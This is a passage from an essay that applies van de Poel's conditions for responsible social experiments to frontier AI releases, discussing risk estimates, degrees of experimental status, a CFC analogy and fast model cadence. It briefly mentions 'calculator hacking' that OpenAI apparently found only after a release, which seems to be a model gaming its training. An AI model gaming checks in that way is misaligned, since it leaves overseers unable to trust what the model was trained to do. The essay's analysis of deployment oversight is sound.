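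Researchers running such a trial must have something to find out, such as which drug works better, but they don't have to be ignorant of the dangers. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update with a small group of users was likewise an experiment in the ordinary sense, and would have been one even if the company had known every risk exactly.

A reliable estimate of risk would weaken some of van de Poel's sixteen conditions more than others.

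| Condition | Effect of a reliable risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first | Less would remain to learn |
| Monitor the effects and scale up gradually | Less urgent, but someone still has to check the estimate |
| Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | Still needed, because a number doesn't settle who may accept the risk |
| Let people withdraw | Still needed, since some may reject a risk that others accept |
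| Share hazards and benefits fairly | Still needed, because an average can hide who gets hurt |
| Compensate people for irreversible harm | Still needed, and easier to budget for |

An opponent could object that the last four conditions are fair requirements for any risky technology. People who live near a planned chemical plant may want a say in it and compensation for accidents, even if engineers have run similar plants for decades. This is a good objection to using the conditions as proof that an AI release with calculable risks would still be an experiment. It also means a developer would still have those duties after calculating the risks well.

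Van de Poel judges whether a technology is experimental by experience of its actual use, so a calculation made before release wouldn't by itself end its experimental status. He accepts that people can learn about risks from simulations and laboratory tests, but thinks large unknowns often remain until a technology is in use. His framework requires developers to try such methods before they introduce the technology, which makes pre-deployment evaluation one of the conditions for running the experiment responsibly.

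Experience matters even if a forecast is just as accurate, because people usually find out how accurate a forecasting method is by comparing its forecasts with what happened. OpenAI's researchers, for example, could discover the large error in their forecast of calculator hacking only after the release. If a method proved accurate over many releases, developers would have good reason to trust it for the next similar model, but that trust would also rest on operational experience with earlier models.

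### Degrees of experiment

If one possible unlisted effect were enough to make a technology experimental, every technology would be experimental, because nobody can list every possible effect of a bridge or a kettle. Regulators could not then use the label to identify which products need special care.

Van de Poel avoids this by judging each effect of a technology separately and by degree. He admits that the line is hard to draw and that the amount of experience needed depends on the technology and the effect. Each condition is a moral duty that a stronger reason can override, and he expects people to revise the conditions as they learn from using them.

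For frontier AI, this means asking about particular effects. Developers have seen chatbots make false statements in an enormous number of conversations, so this problem is much less experimental than it was. They have a few years of experience with people who rely on chatbots every day, but little good evidence about the long-term effects. They have hardly any experience with millions of agents negotiating with one another on behalf of different people. The same model could need only routine checks as a chatbot but a slow, closely watched introduction as an agent.

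Long experience isn't always enough either. After decades of using CFCs, people knew whether the gases caused poisoning or fires, but nobody had been looking for damage to the ozone layer. The number of years or users is therefore a poor measure of experience unless someone has watched for the relevant effect long enough to see it.

This is harder for AI because companies replace models quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If a company kept up that pace and one of its models had a harmful effect that took two years to become visible, the company would have released nine more models by the time anyone noticed.
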